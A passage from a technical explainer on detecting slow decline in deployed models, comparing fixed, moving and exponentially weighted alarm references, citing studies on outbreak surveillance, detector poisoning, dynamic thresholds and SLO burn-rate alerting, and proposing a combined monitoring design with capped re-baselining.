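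In every case, the detection rate rose steeply from near 0% to near 100% as the drift rate increased. The drift rate at which this happened, called the drift threshold, depended on the robot and the detector's settings. For HalfCheetah, the drift threshold ranged from 0.0003 to 0.004 within the first family alone. A more accurate world model didn't lower it, because the detectors measure the error relative to its normal variation. The drift threshold was also hard to predict for a new robot. Hopper had the highest one despite having the smallest baseline prediction error. On Walker2d, detectors fired in 12% to 44% of episodes with almost no drift, and none separated drift from noise well.

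Hong interprets the steep rise as a boundary below which the world model absorbs drift as normal variation. But the boundary must depend partly on the length of the episode. If a detector fires once the offset reaches some size D, and the drift lasts T steps, it can detect only drift rates of at least

D / T.

Over an episode of T = 700 steps, a drift rate of 0.002 produces an offset of 1.4. A rate of 0.0002 would produce the same offset after 7,000 steps. These detectors would not adapt to the slower drift in the meantime, because their baseline comes from before the drift and never changes. The experiment shows that each system has a noise level that drift must exceed, but not that a sufficiently slow drift would escape detection forever.

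Hong also claims that none of the three families detects periodic drift. In this test, the offset followed a sine wave with peak ε and a cycle of 100 steps, and Hong reports detection rates indistinguishable from zero even at ε = 0.5. The comparison with linear drift is uneven, because at the same ε the linear offset grows to 700 times the periodic peak. In Hong's illustration, at ε = 0.01, the linear offset reaches 7 and the periodic offset peaks at 0.01.

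Hong says that positive and negative deviations cancel over each cycle. That can't be the whole explanation, because the monitor uses squared errors, which are never negative. The reported zero rates are also hard to reconcile with the Walker2d results, where the detectors often fired without any meaningful drift.

Some evidence favors Hong's claim. At the lowest HalfCheetah threshold, 0.0003, the linear offset reaches only 0.21 by the end of the episode, less than half the peak of the strongest periodic drift. If the same detector settings missed the periodic drift, the size of the offset alone doesn't explain the difference in detection. A fair test would use the same peak and the same detectors for both kinds of drift.

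Hong's most practical finding is that at ε = 0.05, no detector fired in time for Hopper, a one-legged robot that falls easily. Hopper fell an average of 25 steps after the drift began, and Hong estimates that the detectors needed about 50 steps of drifting data. About half of Hopper's episodes ended in a fall even with almost no drift, so the drift didn't cause every fall, but it clearly made falls happen sooner.

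A deployed model rarely has such a definite moment of failure, but its operator can still need to detect a decline before the error grows too large. In the running example, the error reaches 9% on day 50, and there is a 65% chance that the 3σ alarm has not sounded by then. If the operator can tolerate no more than 9%, a better detector may not be enough. The operator may also need more labels per day or a way to limit the damage before the evidence is clear.

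Hong also rejects CUSUM (cumulative sum), which adds up small excesses over a reference and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. Its false-positive rate was above 95% in these experiments, which Hong attributes to prediction errors that vary over time even without drift. Such variation can cause false alarms, but a higher limit would have reduced them, and Hong doesn't report the settings. The result is therefore evidence against only one unspecified version of CUSUM on this signal. A fair comparison would set every detector to the same false-alarm rate before measuring how quickly each one found the drift.

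## Why does a threshold that follows recent performance absorb a slow decline?

An adaptive threshold compares today's error with recent error, and in a slow decline recent error is almost as high as today's. In the running example, a reference based on the last 30 days rises by 0.02 percentage points a day, as fast as the error itself. The gap between the two stays the same however bad the model becomes, so the alarm is no more likely to sound at the end of the year than in the second month.

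### Why operators let the reference move

Operators adopt adaptive thresholds mainly because fixed ones raise too many alarms when normal conditions change. Suppose a healthy model's error varies seasonally by two percentage points above and below 8%. With the fixed limit of 11.6%, the alarm would sound about nine times a year, nearly always around the seasonal peak. With a limit 3σ above a 30-day reference, it would sound once or twice a year.

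Traffic growth causes a similar problem. If a service's traffic doubles, a per-output check flags twice as many outputs, and a fixed limit on that number soon becomes useless.

A recent reference also needs little history. After the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, health departments wanted outbreak alarms they could use immediately, but most existing methods needed at least five years of data. *Comparing Aberration Detection Methods with Simulated Data* (Hutwagner, Browne and colleagues, 2005) describes the system that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention developed in response, the Early Aberration Reporting System (EARS). Its three newer methods, C1, C2 and C3, take their reference from a single week of daily case counts. C1 and C2 raise an alarm when today's count is more than three standard deviations above that week's mean. Because the week belongs to the current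 season, the methods need no separate seasonal correction.

In simulations, C3 detected 82% of outbreaks, about the same as a CUSUM method with five years of history, while C1 and C2 detected 60% and 71%. C3 also raised fewer false alarms than the CUSUM method, raising none on 95% of outbreak-free days compared with 89% for CUSUM. These are good results for a week of data, but every simulated outbreak ended and the counts returned to normal, whereas a declining model doesn't recover by itself.

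### A 30-day average as the reference

If the error rises by a points a day, it was ka points lower k days ago. The average reading in a 30-day reference is 15.5 days old, so the expected gap between today's error and the reference is

a × (1 + 2 + … + 30) / 30 = 15.5a.

With a window of W days, the gap is a(W + 1)/2 once the drift has filled the window. It then stops growing, regardless of the time since launch or the total loss. For a = 0.02 and W = 30, the gap is 0.31 points, about a quarter of σ.

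Under a normal approximation, a reading now sets off the alarm if it is 2.74σ above its expected value, instead of 3σ. The daily chance of an alarm is about 0.30%, compared with 0.135% for a healthy model, so the declining model sets off roughly one alarm in a year in which its error nearly doubles. The exact binomial distribution and the noise in the reference raise both rates, to nearly two alarms a year for the declining model and about one for a healthy one.

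| Day | True error | 30-day reference | Adaptive limit | Fixed limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8.6% | 8.3% | 12.0% | 11.6% |
| 100 | 10.0% | 9.7% | 13.7% | 11.6% |
| 182 | 11.6% | 11.3% | 15.6% | 11.6% |
| 365 | 15.3% | 15.0% | 19.8% | 11.6% |

At launch, graders would have had to find 59 wrong outputs in the sample of 500 to set off the adaptive alarm, and by day 365 that number had risen to 99.

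An adaptive alarm is also weak evidence of decline, because the declining model triggers it only about twice as often as a healthy one does. If one in 20 monitored models were declining at this rate, about 90% of the adaptive alarms would be false, compared with slightly more than half for the fixed threshold on day 61.

A longer window widens the gap. The figures below assume a normal distribution with σ at its launch value, and they apply once the drift has lasted at least as long as the window.

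| Length of window | Expected gap | Gap in units of σ | Chance of an alarm each day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.08 points | 0.07 | 0.17% |
| 30 days | 0.31 points | 0.26 | 0.30% |
| 90 days | 0.91 points | 0.75 | 1.2% |
| 180 days | 1.81 points | 1.49 | 6.6% |

For the expected gap to reach 3σ, the window would have to be about a year long. A reference that averages over a whole year no longer follows the seasons, so the seasonal alarms would return. With the 30-day window, the error would have to rise by 0.235 points a day, nearly twelve times the example's rate. At that speed, the whole year's decline would take a month. (ADWIN, a detector whose window grows while the data look stable, behaves differently.)

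Averaging the recent readings as well helps only a little. If the example's operator compared a seven-day average with a 30-day one, as MOSS does, the difference would be about 0.23 points, with a standard deviation of 0.40. That is more than half a standard deviation instead of a quarter, but the difference still doesn't grow as the decline continues.

### Exponentially weighted references

Another common reference is an exponentially weighted average, which the system updates after each reading:

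m_t = (1 − λ) m_{t−1} + λ x_t.

Here x_t is today's reading, m_t is the new reference, and λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the newest reading. The weight of each older reading shrinks by the same fraction every day but never reaches zero.

Let e_t be the expected gap between today's error and yesterday's reference. Each update closes a fraction λ of the gap, and each day of drift adds a, so

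e_{t+1} = (1 − λ) e_t + a.

The gap grows until the two effects balance, which happens when λe = a. It therefore settles at

a / λ.

If the alarm limit is h above the reference, the expected gap reaches h only if a is greater than λh. With λ = 2/31, or about 0.065, the gap settles at 0.31 points, the same as with the 30-day window. A smaller λ leaves a larger gap but makes the reference adapt more slowly. At λ = 0.01, the gap settles at 2 points, or 1.6σ, and takes about 100 days to reach 63% of that. The reference would then also lag well behind seasonal changes.

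The minimum rate λh doesn't depend on how long the monitoring lasts, so a drift slower than λh can continue for years without the expected gap reaching the limit. In Hong's robot simulations, which used a fixed baseline, the drift threshold did depend on the length of monitoring.

Random noise will still set off an occasional alarm, as in the running example. The result applies only to alarms that evaluate each day separately. A statistic that summed the daily gaps would reveal a gap of a quarter of σ that recurs every day.

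### Recomputing the noise estimate

Many systems recalculate the noise as well as the mean, which raises the limit further. In the running example, the binomial formula gives σ from the error rate. As the reference rises from 8% to 15%, the 3σ margin above it grows from 3.6 to 4.8 points, so the adaptive limit in the table rises by more than the error does.

Some systems instead estimate σ directly from the spread of recent readings. The estimate then includes the drift, because a rising series is more spread out than a flat one. With daily variance σ² and a steady rise of a over W days, the estimated variance is on average

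σ² + a²W(W + 1)/12.

For the example model and a 30-day window, the drift raises the estimated standard deviation by only about 1%, because the daily noise is much larger than the drift.

For fast drift, the effect is much larger. If the rise is so steep that the daily noise hardly matters, the gap is a(W + 1)/2 and the estimated standard deviation is a√(W(W + 1)/12). Their ratio is

√(3(W + 1)/W),

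which is 1.76 for a 30-day window. The slope a has dropped out. Once a straight-line rise has filled the window, its expected gap can't reach three estimated standard deviations, however steep it is. The monitor's best chance to detect a steep rise is at the beginning, while most of the window still contains earlier readings.

### Forecast recovery

Industrial process control has another form of the same problem. Successive measurements in a factory often resemble each other, which breaks the assumptions of an ordinary control chart. A common solution is to fit a time-series model, forecast each measurement from the previous ones, and chart the forecast errors. After a lasting fault, however, the forecast adapts to the new level and the errors shrink again. *Monitoring Autocorrelated Processes* (Tang, 2011) calls this forecast recovery and calculates its size for six models.

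One of these models produces the same forecasts as an exponentially weighted average with λ = 0.1. If the process jumps to a new level, the share of the jump that remains in the forecast error after k periods is 0.9^k. About half is gone after seven periods and almost all of it after 50. Tang describes this as a limited window for catching the shift and warns that an engineer who misses the window can't detect the shift later. *A simulation study of the impact of forecast recovery for control charts* (2002) also reports that forecast recovery significantly affects the charts' performance.

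A slow decline is a series of small jumps, and each one fades in this way. Today's jump adds *a* to the gap, yesterday's adds *a*(1 − λ), the one before adds *a*(1 − λ)², and so on. These terms sum to *a*/λ, the same limit as before. The monitor registers only the most recent jumps because the reference has already adjusted to the older ones.

A threshold that follows recent performance can also miss a sudden fault. Suppose the example model's error jumps from 8% to 10% and stays there. The fixed limit has a 96% chance of raising an alarm within 30 days. With the 30-day reference, the chance is about two in three, because the gap between the current error and the reference shrinks every day. After 30 days, the reference has reached 10%, and the model sets off alarms only at the false-alarm rate.

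Forecast recovery is incomplete in some of Tang's models because the forecast keeps returning toward the original mean, which leaves part of the fault in the errors. In one model, the errors permanently retain 20% of a jump, and in another they retain all of it. If 20% of a steady decline remained, about 1.5 points would be visible after the example model had lost 7.3 points, and this remainder would grow with the total loss. With the exponentially weighted average, the errors retain none of a jump permanently because the forecast has no tie to the original mean.

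Tang proposes a chart with a head start, meaning that its statistic begins partway to the alarm limit. When the forecast adapts to a jump in the mean, this chart detects the jump better than an ordinary CUSUM does. The head start suits a jump because the gap between the observed value and the forecast is largest at the start. In slow drift, the gap starts near zero and grows to only a/λ, so there is no early peak to detect.

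### Leaving a gap before the baseline

If recent readings contaminate the reference, an obvious repair is to leave them out. C2 and C3 do this by ignoring the two most recent days and taking their mean and standard deviation from the seven days before those. If the window ends g days earlier, every reading in it is g days older. The expected gap becomes

a(g + (W + 1)/2),

so the repair adds exactly a × g. In the running example, leaving out two days adds 0.04 points to the gap of 0.31. Leaving out 30 days brings it to 0.91 points, still only three quarters of σ. For the expected gap to reach 3σ, the operator would have to leave out about 166 days. The reference would then be almost six months old on average, and seasonal changes would again cause alarms.

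A two-day gap works better for outbreaks because they develop within days. Fricker, Hegler and Dunfee (2008), in *Comparing syndromic surveillance detection methods*, simulated outbreaks in which the number of extra cases rose in a straight line to a peak and fell back over 3 to 15 days. They set every method's limit to allow one false signal per 100 days on average. When outbreaks were large, C1 missed long outbreaks more often than shorter ones. If it didn't detect an outbreak early, the outbreak's own cases entered the seven-day baseline and made later cases look normal. The two-day gap in C2 removed much of this problem, but C2 also began to miss more outbreaks at the longest durations.

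A longer baseline helped more. In one simulated setting, C1 and C2 detected only about 25% to 35% of medium-sized outbreaks, while a CUSUM with a 56-day baseline detected nearly 80% of the longest-lasting ones. The CUSUM also accumulates evidence across days, so baseline length doesn't explain the whole difference. But a CUSUM with a seven-day baseline had the same contamination problem as C1, which suggests that accumulation alone was not enough.

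The earlier calculation for steep rises also applies to EARS. C1 and C2 estimate their standard deviation from the same seven days as their mean. On a noiseless straight-line rise that has filled the baseline, C1 would equal 1.85 and C2 would equal 2.78 at any slope, both below the alarm limit of 3. C3 would raise an alarm because it adds up the amounts by which C2 exceeds 1 over three days. But for a slow rise in noisy data, all three depend on a very small gap between the current value and the baseline mean.

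The 56-day baseline has another weakness when decline is slow. Fricker and colleagues fitted a straight line through the 56 days, adjusted for the day of the week, and compared each new count with the line's forecast. This lets the monitor follow seasonal change without treating it as an outbreak. But when a model's error rises steadily for more than 56 days, the fitted line rises with it and forecasts the next day's error correctly. The expected gap between the forecast and the actual error is then zero, which is smaller than the gap with a plain average.

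### Updating only when no alarm sounds

Another repair is a gate that keeps suspicious readings out of the reference, for example by skipping any day with an alarm or freezing the reference until the alarm ends. This keeps out a large fault, but only if the fault triggers an alarm. In the running example, skipping alarm days would exclude about two days in the year, and the reference would keep rising on the others.

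A stricter rule would freeze the reference at the first alarm until an engineer clears the alarm, so the threshold would behave like a fixed one from then on. However, the first alarm would typically come around day 135, when the limit had already risen to about 14.5%, a level the true error wouldn't reach until day 324. Healthy models would also trigger about half as many freezes as declining ones, so engineers would spend much of their time clearing false alarms.

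Security researchers have shown that an attacker could exploit this weakness. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) examined a detector for Abilene, a US research network. Each week, the detector learned normal traffic patterns from the previous week's data and flagged traffic that didn't fit them. To flood one route later without setting off an alarm, the attacker first added extra traffic, called chaff, to make large variations on that route look normal.

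On clean data, the detector missed 4% of simulated floods. After a single week of chaff that raised traffic on the affected links by an average of 10%, it missed 24%. When the attacker instead increased the volume by 5% each week for three weeks, the detector missed about half.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) explain in *ANTIDOTE* that the detector did have a gate, since each week's retraining left out any traffic that the previous version had flagged. But chaff that escaped detection entered the next week's training data and made the detector accept slightly more chaff, so the attacker never had to make a change large enough to stand out. These figures are now of historical interest because they describe one older detector. The paper also tested the slow attacks on simulated weeks with no longer-term trend, because the real traffic changed too much for the detector to work reliably.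 Rubinstein and colleagues note that when traffic changes that much, a learner can't tell harmless drift from poisoning.

Their proposed defense replaces the usual measures of center and spread with robust ones, such as the median, that a few extreme values hardly affect. It greatly reduced the success of several poisoning attacks. A median would not help with the slow decline in the running example, because no single reading is extreme. When readings rise in a straight line, the median of the last 30 equals their mean, apart from noise, so the expected gap stays at 0.31 points.

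*Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) reports that neural-network detectors for industrial control systems were robust to poisoning even when the operator kept retraining them. However, an attacker has to shift the detector toward accepting one particular attack, while a model's decline can go undetected as long as it is slow enough for each new reading to pass as normal.

The clearest recent test of a gate comes from radio monitoring. In *When Does Spatial Cooperation Help?*, Ardic and Koyuncu (2026) simulated receivers that learn the normal background power of a radio band and raise an alarm when an unauthorized transmitter appears. Normal power also drifts, for example as temperature affects the hardware, so each receiver keeps updating its estimate using an exponentially weighted average (λ = 0.015) combined with its neighbors' estimates.

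In the first test, a strong transmitter was on for 800 samples. A receiver without a gate absorbed the signal into its background estimate, and its anomaly score fell below the alarm limit about 150 samples in. With a gate that froze the estimate, the alarm continued throughout. But the true background kept drifting, so the frozen estimate was 0.79 decibels too low by the end, and the receiver took 306 samples to recover after the transmitter stopped. A drift-aware version, which kept moving the estimate along its previous trend while the gate was closed, recovered in 50 samples.

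Ardic and Koyuncu then increased the transmitter's power gradually, to 1.8 decibels over 1,200 samples. The signal stayed below the gate's limits in every simulated run, so the gate never protected the estimate. The version with a freezing gate absorbed 1.73 of the 1.8 decibels. The drift-aware version absorbed 1.84 decibels, more than the whole signal, because it had learned the transmitter's rise as a background trend. Its estimate overshot to 2.01 decibels after the power leveled off.

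The formula for exponentially weighted references predicts this result well. The power rose by 0.0015 decibels per sample, so a/λ gives a gap of 0.1 decibels, and the actual gap was 0.07. The power would have had to rise more than ten times as fast for the expected gap to reach the gate's limit of 1 decibel. The formula leaves out the exchange between receivers, so the close agreement is partly luck, but the gap was clearly far too small to close the gate.

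Gates can also miss faults that come and go. The gate in these tests averaged its evidence over about ten samples. It let 8.6% of samples into the estimate when the transmitter sent 100 in one continuous burst, compared with 99.6% when the transmitter sent them one at a time. Adding a second gate that tested each sample separately kept out many more of the short bursts. For a deployed model, the nearest equivalent to these bursts is a serving fault that affects a few requests at a time. The second gate is much less suited to slow drift, because each reading differs from the reference by less than the normal noise.

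## Should the reference stay fixed, follow recent data, or both?

A fixed reference, such as the error at launch, shows whether the model has become worse than the one its owners agreed to deploy, though this comparison loses relevance as users and tasks change. A moving reference, such as the recent average error, shows whether something has changed in the past few weeks, but a loss that built up over a year barely registers. Some researchers argue that thresholds should change over time, while others doubt that any choice of window can show whether drift has occurred. Several practical designs use both references.

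### The case for changing thresholds

Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) study systems in which an alarm starts automatic retraining, in *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination*. A detector calculates a statistic S from recent labeled data and raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold θ. They judge θ by the model's accuracy over the whole data stream, so the measure includes the effects of every retraining. They state three theorems and give the proofs in an extended version with the same title (2025).

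The first theorem is that perfect detection, with no delay and no false alarms, may not give the best accuracy. The proof includes a case of gradual drift. Suppose a transition lasts t_g steps. A perfect detector retrains the model at every step of it, with an average accuracy of A_g. A late detector keeps the old model, with accuracy A_old, until t_w steps after the transition has ended, and then retrains once. If both models eventually reach the accuracy A_new and adapt equally well, the late detector does better when

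t_g (A_old − A_g) > t_w (A_new − A_old).

For example, suppose the transition lasts 100 steps, the old model is 84% accurate, and constant retraining gives 80% accuracy during the transition and 90% afterwards. A detector can then be up to 66 steps late and still give higher overall accuracy than constant retraining.

The second theorem is that no single threshold is best for every dataset, model and retraining method. The proof compares a stream that changes permanently with one that changes for a single case and then returns to normal. A threshold sensitive enough to catch the permanent change at once also reacts to the brief one, causing two unnecessary retrainings.

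The third theorem is the one that seems to settle the choice between fixed and adaptive thresholds:

max A(changing thresholds) ≥ max A(constant thresholds).

The proof divides the stream into segments with one drift each, finds the best constant threshold for each segment, and switches between them. The inequality can be proved without this construction, because a constant threshold is a special case of a changing one. The best changing threshold therefore can't be worse than the best constant one, and the worst changing threshold is at least as bad as the worst constant one.

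The paper also claims that changing thresholds are strictly better when the segments have different best values. This treats the segments as independent, but a model's accuracy in one segment depends on how it was retrained in earlier ones. Also, nobody can know the best threshold for a segment until it is over. A threshold set from the last 30 days is one of infinitely many rules the theorem covers, and the theorem gives no reason to think it is a good one.

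### Three candidate models after an alarm

The algorithm that Lu and colleagues propose, Dynamic Threshold Determination (DTD), doesn't simply follow recent performance. When S exceeds θ, it runs three candidate models side by side on the next few batches of data:

- One candidate retrains on the previous batch, as if the alarm had come too late. If this candidate is the most accurate, DTD lowers θ to the previous value of S.
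- Another retrains on the current batch, as if the alarm had come at the right time. If it wins, θ stays the same.
- The third is the existing model, kept as if the alarm were false. If it wins, DTD raises θ slightly above the current value of S.

The winning candidate becomes the live model. Results changed little for comparisons lasting one to ten batches, and the paper suggests three. The extra computing is modest, at most about three times the normal amount while the comparison lasts, but every batch needs labels.

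The best-known result comes from Airline, a dataset of 58,000 flights in 58 batches, on which the model predicts delays. HDDM-W, a standard detector, raised 36 alarms, and the model's average accuracy was 48.6%. With DTD, there were three alarms and the accuracy was 58.3%. The model, a simple naive Bayes classifier, learned from every batch but restarted from scratch after each alarm. With 36 alarms in 58 batches, it rarely had time to learn much, so the improvement probably came from restarting it less often. When the same model trained only after alarms, DTD raised its accuracy by just 1.3 points.

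With naive Bayes, DTD improved accuracy in 116 of 128 comparisons across eight detectors, eight data streams and two training schedules. It reduced accuracy in 11, ten of them on the three real-world datasets, which supplied only 48 of the comparisons. The table shows some of the less favorable results and one of the largest gains.

| Detector | Model and training | Data | Accuracy with fixed θ | Accuracy with DTD |
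|---|---|---|---|---|
| HDDM-A | Naive Bayes, after alarms only | Airline | 55.6% | 52.2% |
| DDM | Naive Bayes, after alarms only | Electricity prices | 67.6% | 66.4% |
| PUDD-1 | Neural network, every batch | Airline | 63.3% | 62.5% |
| KSWIN | Neural network, every batch | Sine (synthetic) | 77.7% | 94.1% |

Lu and colleagues explain the losses by chance: a candidate can do well during the short comparison without being the better choice.

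None of this shows that DTD detects slow decline. The Sine, Mixed and SEA streams, which produced most of the gains, change abruptly at every tenth batch. DTD also adjusts θ only after an alarm, so if θ is too high for a slow drift to trigger one, DTD does not lower it. When an alarm sounds, the old model may be only slightly worse than a candidate retrained on one small batch, or may even be better. DTD would then treat the alarm as false and raise θ, which would delay the next alarm.

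### The Window Dilemma

Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, question whether drift detection is a well-defined task. A detector typically takes a window of recent data, splits it in two and tests whether the parts differ. But if the world keeps changing, each observation may come from its own distribution, so each part is a mixture. The test result then depends on where the window starts, ends and is split.

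One example is a window of data from a normally distributed variable whose standard deviation is 1 and whose mean rises by 1 every ten time steps, from 0 to 10. If the window is split near the start, the first part is close to the original distribution, but the second mixes everything that came later. If it is split near the end, the second part is close to the final distribution, but the first mixes everything that came earlier. With a split in the middle, neither part resembles the distribution at either end.

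In this example, the means of the two parts differ by about 5, half of the true change, wherever the split is. The same holds for any straight-line rise. If the operator in the running example split the first year in two, the average errors of the parts would differ by about 3.65 percentage points, although the error had risen by 7.3. Splitting a 30-day window would give a difference of 0.3 points. How much drift a detector measures therefore depends on the window, even when the decline is steady.

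Gower-Winter and colleagues add that nobody can check most detections, because real data streams don't come with a record of when they changed. Researchers instead measure whether a model becomes more accurate when a detector controls its retraining. But retraining on newer data can raise accuracy even when the alarm was wrong, and Gower-Winter and colleagues note that detectors that fire more often tend to do better, up to a point. The same objection applies to DTD, whose accuracy on Airline shows that the new retraining schedule suited the model better, but not that the three remaining alarms were correct.

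One study tested whether detectors are worth using by comparing them with simpler strategies on 11 data streams, including electricity prices, weather and insect recordings. Each model predicted each case before receiving its correct label. The table gives each method's median rank, where lower is better.

| Method | Median rank |
|---|---|
| Adaptive random forest, with built-in drift detectors | 2 |
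| Aggregated Mondrian forest, no detector | 3 |
| Random forest retrained regularly on all past data | 3 |
| Random forest retrained regularly on recent data only | 4 |
| Best single models with a drift detector | 9 |
| Single tree reset on a schedule | 13 |
| Random forest trained once at the start | 14 |

The adaptive and Mondrian forests could learn after every case, while the ordinary random forests could learn only at scheduled retrainings. When Gower-Winter and colleagues put all four on the same schedule, one of the two regularly retrained random forests was the most accurate on every stream.

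The results are good evidence that the type of model and regular retraining can matter more than a detector. Detectors can still help, though. For single trees, the best detectors had a median rank of 9, compared with 13 for both scheduled resets and no resets. Gower-Winter and colleagues don't dismiss detection, but they want researchers to study where and how data change, as well as whether they have changed.

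Scheduled retraining also can't replace monitoring, because it doesn't fix serving faults and the new model may still be worse than the one its owners accepted at launch.

### A tolerance that labels can check

The objection is much weaker when an alarm concerns the model's error instead of drift. "The model got more than 10% of last month's outputs wrong" describes a definite set of outputs. An audit sample gives an estimate of the error rate, and if anyone disputes it, graders can check more of that month's outputs, or all of them. They don't need to know when, or whether, the data changed.

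Podkopaev and Ramdas test whether the error has risen above its original level by more than a stated tolerance, which can be absolute or relative. For the example model, an absolute tolerance of 2 points and a relative tolerance of 25% both give a limit of 10%. If an update cut the error to 5% and the operator adopted that as the new reference, the absolute tolerance would give a limit of 7% and the relative tolerance a limit of 6.25%.

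Zhang and colleagues turn the tolerance into an alarm rule by calculating a lower bound on the average error since launch and an upper bound on the original error. The alarm sounds when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance. If the true average never exceeds the original error by more than the tolerance, the chance of any false alarm, however long monitoring continues, stays below a level the operator chooses in advance.

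The operator still has to choose a period for averaging the error. In the running example, the average since launch doesn't reach 10% until about day 200, when the current error is already 12%. The average over the latest 30 days reaches 10% around day 115. But the period is now part of the standard the operator has agreed to meet, and people can discuss it openly. The window inside a drift detector is a technical setting that changes the result without anyone deciding how much error is acceptable.

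### Two references side by side

Google's developer guide *Production ML systems* recommends two tests before each release. Comparing the new version with the previous one catches a sudden drop in quality, such as one caused by a bug. Checking it against a fixed quality threshold catches a slow decline over many versions. If the validation data no longer resemble live data, the guide advises updating the data but keeping the same threshold.

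The same arrangement works for daily monitoring. An alarm on the moving reference alone suggests a recent change, so engineers can check the latest releases first. An alarm on the fixed reference alone suggests a loss that built up slowly or a change in the traffic. If both sound, a large fault has probably just begun. After the fixed alarm has sounded, the moving one can still detect a new fault on top of the old decline.

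A healthy model may then fail because the new cases are harder, but the developers still have to improve the model or ask its owners to accept a lower standard.

### Error budgets and several time windows

Software teams often base their alarms on service-level objectives (SLOs), like the 95% accuracy target mentioned earlier. If the objective is for 99.9% of requests to succeed over 30 days, the remaining 0.1% may fail, and this share is called the error budget. Google's *Alerting on SLOs* bases alarms on the burn rate, which is the actual error rate divided by the allowed one. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts 30 days, and at 10 it lasts three days.

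An alarm that should sound when a share f of the budget disappears within a window w needs a burn rate of

f × (30 days) / w.

Google recommends starting with three such alarms. Two page an engineer immediately, and the slowest creates a ticket for the next working day. The last two columns show the error rate that would trigger each alarm under a strict objective and under a looser one that might suit the running example.

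| Budget used | Window | Burn rate | Error rate, 99.9% objective | Error rate, 90% objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 hour | 14.4 | 1.44% | 144% |
| 5% | 6 hours | 6 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10% | 3 days | 1 | 0.1% | 10% |

Each alarm also has a second window, one-twelfth as long, in which the burn rate must exceed the same limit. The long window shows that the service has used a significant part of its budget, and the short one shows that the problem is still happening. Without the short window, an alarm could keep sounding long after engineers had fixed the fault.

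Google advises against requiring the error to stay high for a set time before an alarm sounds. In one example, a service fails completely for five minutes out of every ten. An alarm that requires ten minutes of continuous errors never sounds, although each failure uses almost 12% of the monthly error budget. Waiting for three high daily readings in a row has the same weakness, because one reading that is low by chance resets the count.

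Error budgets suit slow decline because the objective stays fixed when performance falls. With a 90% objective, the example model's burn rate is 0.8 at launch, 1 on day 100 and 1.53 after a year. But Google's settings don't transfer directly to model quality. Its one-hour alarm requires a burn rate of 14.4, which for a 90% objective means an impossible error rate of 144%, so the alarm could never sound. Google points out this problem for objectives this loose.

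The windows are also too short for an audit sample. Graders who check 500 outputs a day check about 21 an hour, which gives an error estimate with a standard error of about 6 points. Google describes a similar problem in services with few users, where one failed request out of ten in an hour can set off an alarm. Among other fixes, it suggests using a longer window, pooling related services, and adding artificial traffic, which for a model would mean a probe set. But it warns that successful artificial requests can hide failures that affect real users.

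A team can also lower the objective. Google treats this as a product decision to negotiate with everyone who depends on the service, because it changes what users can expect and when engineers must act.

### Changing the reference by recorded decision

A fixed reference sometimes has to change, for example after an update or when users begin giving the model a different kind of work. The danger is that each change also erases a loss. If r_0 is the launch reference and r_1, r_2, … are later ones, the accepted losses add up to

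(r_1 − r_0) + (r_2 − r_1) + … + (r_n − r_{n−1}) = r_n − r_0.

The total is simple to calculate, but only if somebody has kept r_0. A useful record therefore contains the old and new references, the number of graded outputs used to set each, why the reference changed, who approved the change, and the total since launch. A cap on the total prevents a series of small, reasonable-looking changes to the reference from adding up to a large loss.

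The people who approve a change to the reference should preferably not be the ones whose work it measures. In their study of bio-creep, Feng and colleagues note that drug and device makers have sometimes changed products partly because competitors struggle to compare themselves with a moving benchmark. They also discuss a 2019 US Food and Drug Administration proposal that would have manufacturers describe their planned updates, and the procedure for accepting them, before making any. Updates that followed an approved plan would need no further review by the agency. An operator could likewise write rules for re-baselining before anyone has a reason to want a particular result.

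Some changes don't require a new reference at all. If the mix of traffic changes, the operator can keep the launch error rate e_k for each type of work and update only its share of the traffic, w_k:

expected error = Σ w_k e_k.

For the message classifier described earlier, this reference rises to 10% when complaints grow to a third of the traffic and falls to 6.5% when they shrink to a tenth. In the second case, an observed error of 8% reveals a loss of 1.5 points that the original reference would have hidden. This reference adjusts to changes in the traffic mix but not to changes in the model's performance. However, it requires enough labels for each type, and it can't distinguish harder cases within a type from a decline in the model. Users still receive more wrong answers when the traffic becomes harder, so the operator also needs a limit on the overall error.

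### A combined design for the running example

Suppose the operator of the example model can tolerate an error of up to 10% and keeps the daily sample of 500 outputs. A combined design could have three rules:

1. Every day, compare the sample with the average of the previous 30 days and raise an alarm at 3σ above it.
2. Every 30 days, compare the average of all 15,000 graded outputs with the approved reference, which starts at 8%. Raise an alarm if the average is more than 1 point higher, or above 10% in any case.
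3. Change the approved reference only after an investigation, with a written record, and never accept a total loss of more than 2 points.

The daily check detects large faults quickly. If a fault doubled the error from 8% to 16%, the check would have about a 99% chance of raising an alarm on the first day. It would miss about a third of lasting jumps to 10%, but the monthly check would almost certainly catch those at the end of the first full period.

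The monthly check is also the one that detects slow decline. The table assumes that after the alarm on day 90, the team can't find a fix and the owner accepts the current error.

| Day | Expected 30-day average | Alarm limit | Chance of an alarm at this check | Total accepted loss after the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 8.3% | 9% | 0.1% | 0 |
| 60 | 8.9% | 9% | 35% | 0 |
| 90 | 9.5% | 9% | 98% | 1.5 points |
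| 120 | 10.1% | 10% | 67% | 1.5 points |
| 150 | 10.7% | 10% | over 99% | 1.5 points |

When the next alarm sounds, on day 120 or 150, the owner can't accept the new error because the total accepted loss would exceed 2 points. The team has to repair or replace the model, or ask whoever set the 10% tolerance to change it. Without the cap, an owner who accepted the current error after every alarm would typically make five such decisions in the first year. Each would add 1.5 points or less to the reference, but together they would raise it to 14.3%.

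The monthly alarm typically sounds on day 90, about a month later than the fixed daily alarm. But it's much less likely to be false, because its limit is 1 point above the reference, which is 4.5 standard errors for a healthy model. The daily check still produces about one false alarm a year. A decline that stops before it reaches 1 point may never set off either alarm.

The monthly check also needs an accurate starting reference. If the developers estimated the launch error from only 1,000 outputs and their estimate was one standard error too low, a healthy model would fail the check about one month in four. A reference based on 15,000 outputs would avoid most of this problem, but grading them would take a month at the normal rate. Grading is probably the largest expense, because grading 500 outputs a day at one minute each takes more than eight hours.

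Seasonal changes are harder to handle. If a healthy model's error varied by 2 points above and below 8% over the year, its monthly average would be above the 9% limit for about four months. The operator could set a separate reference for each month, but that would require at least a year of data, and the example model's error would have nearly doubled by then.

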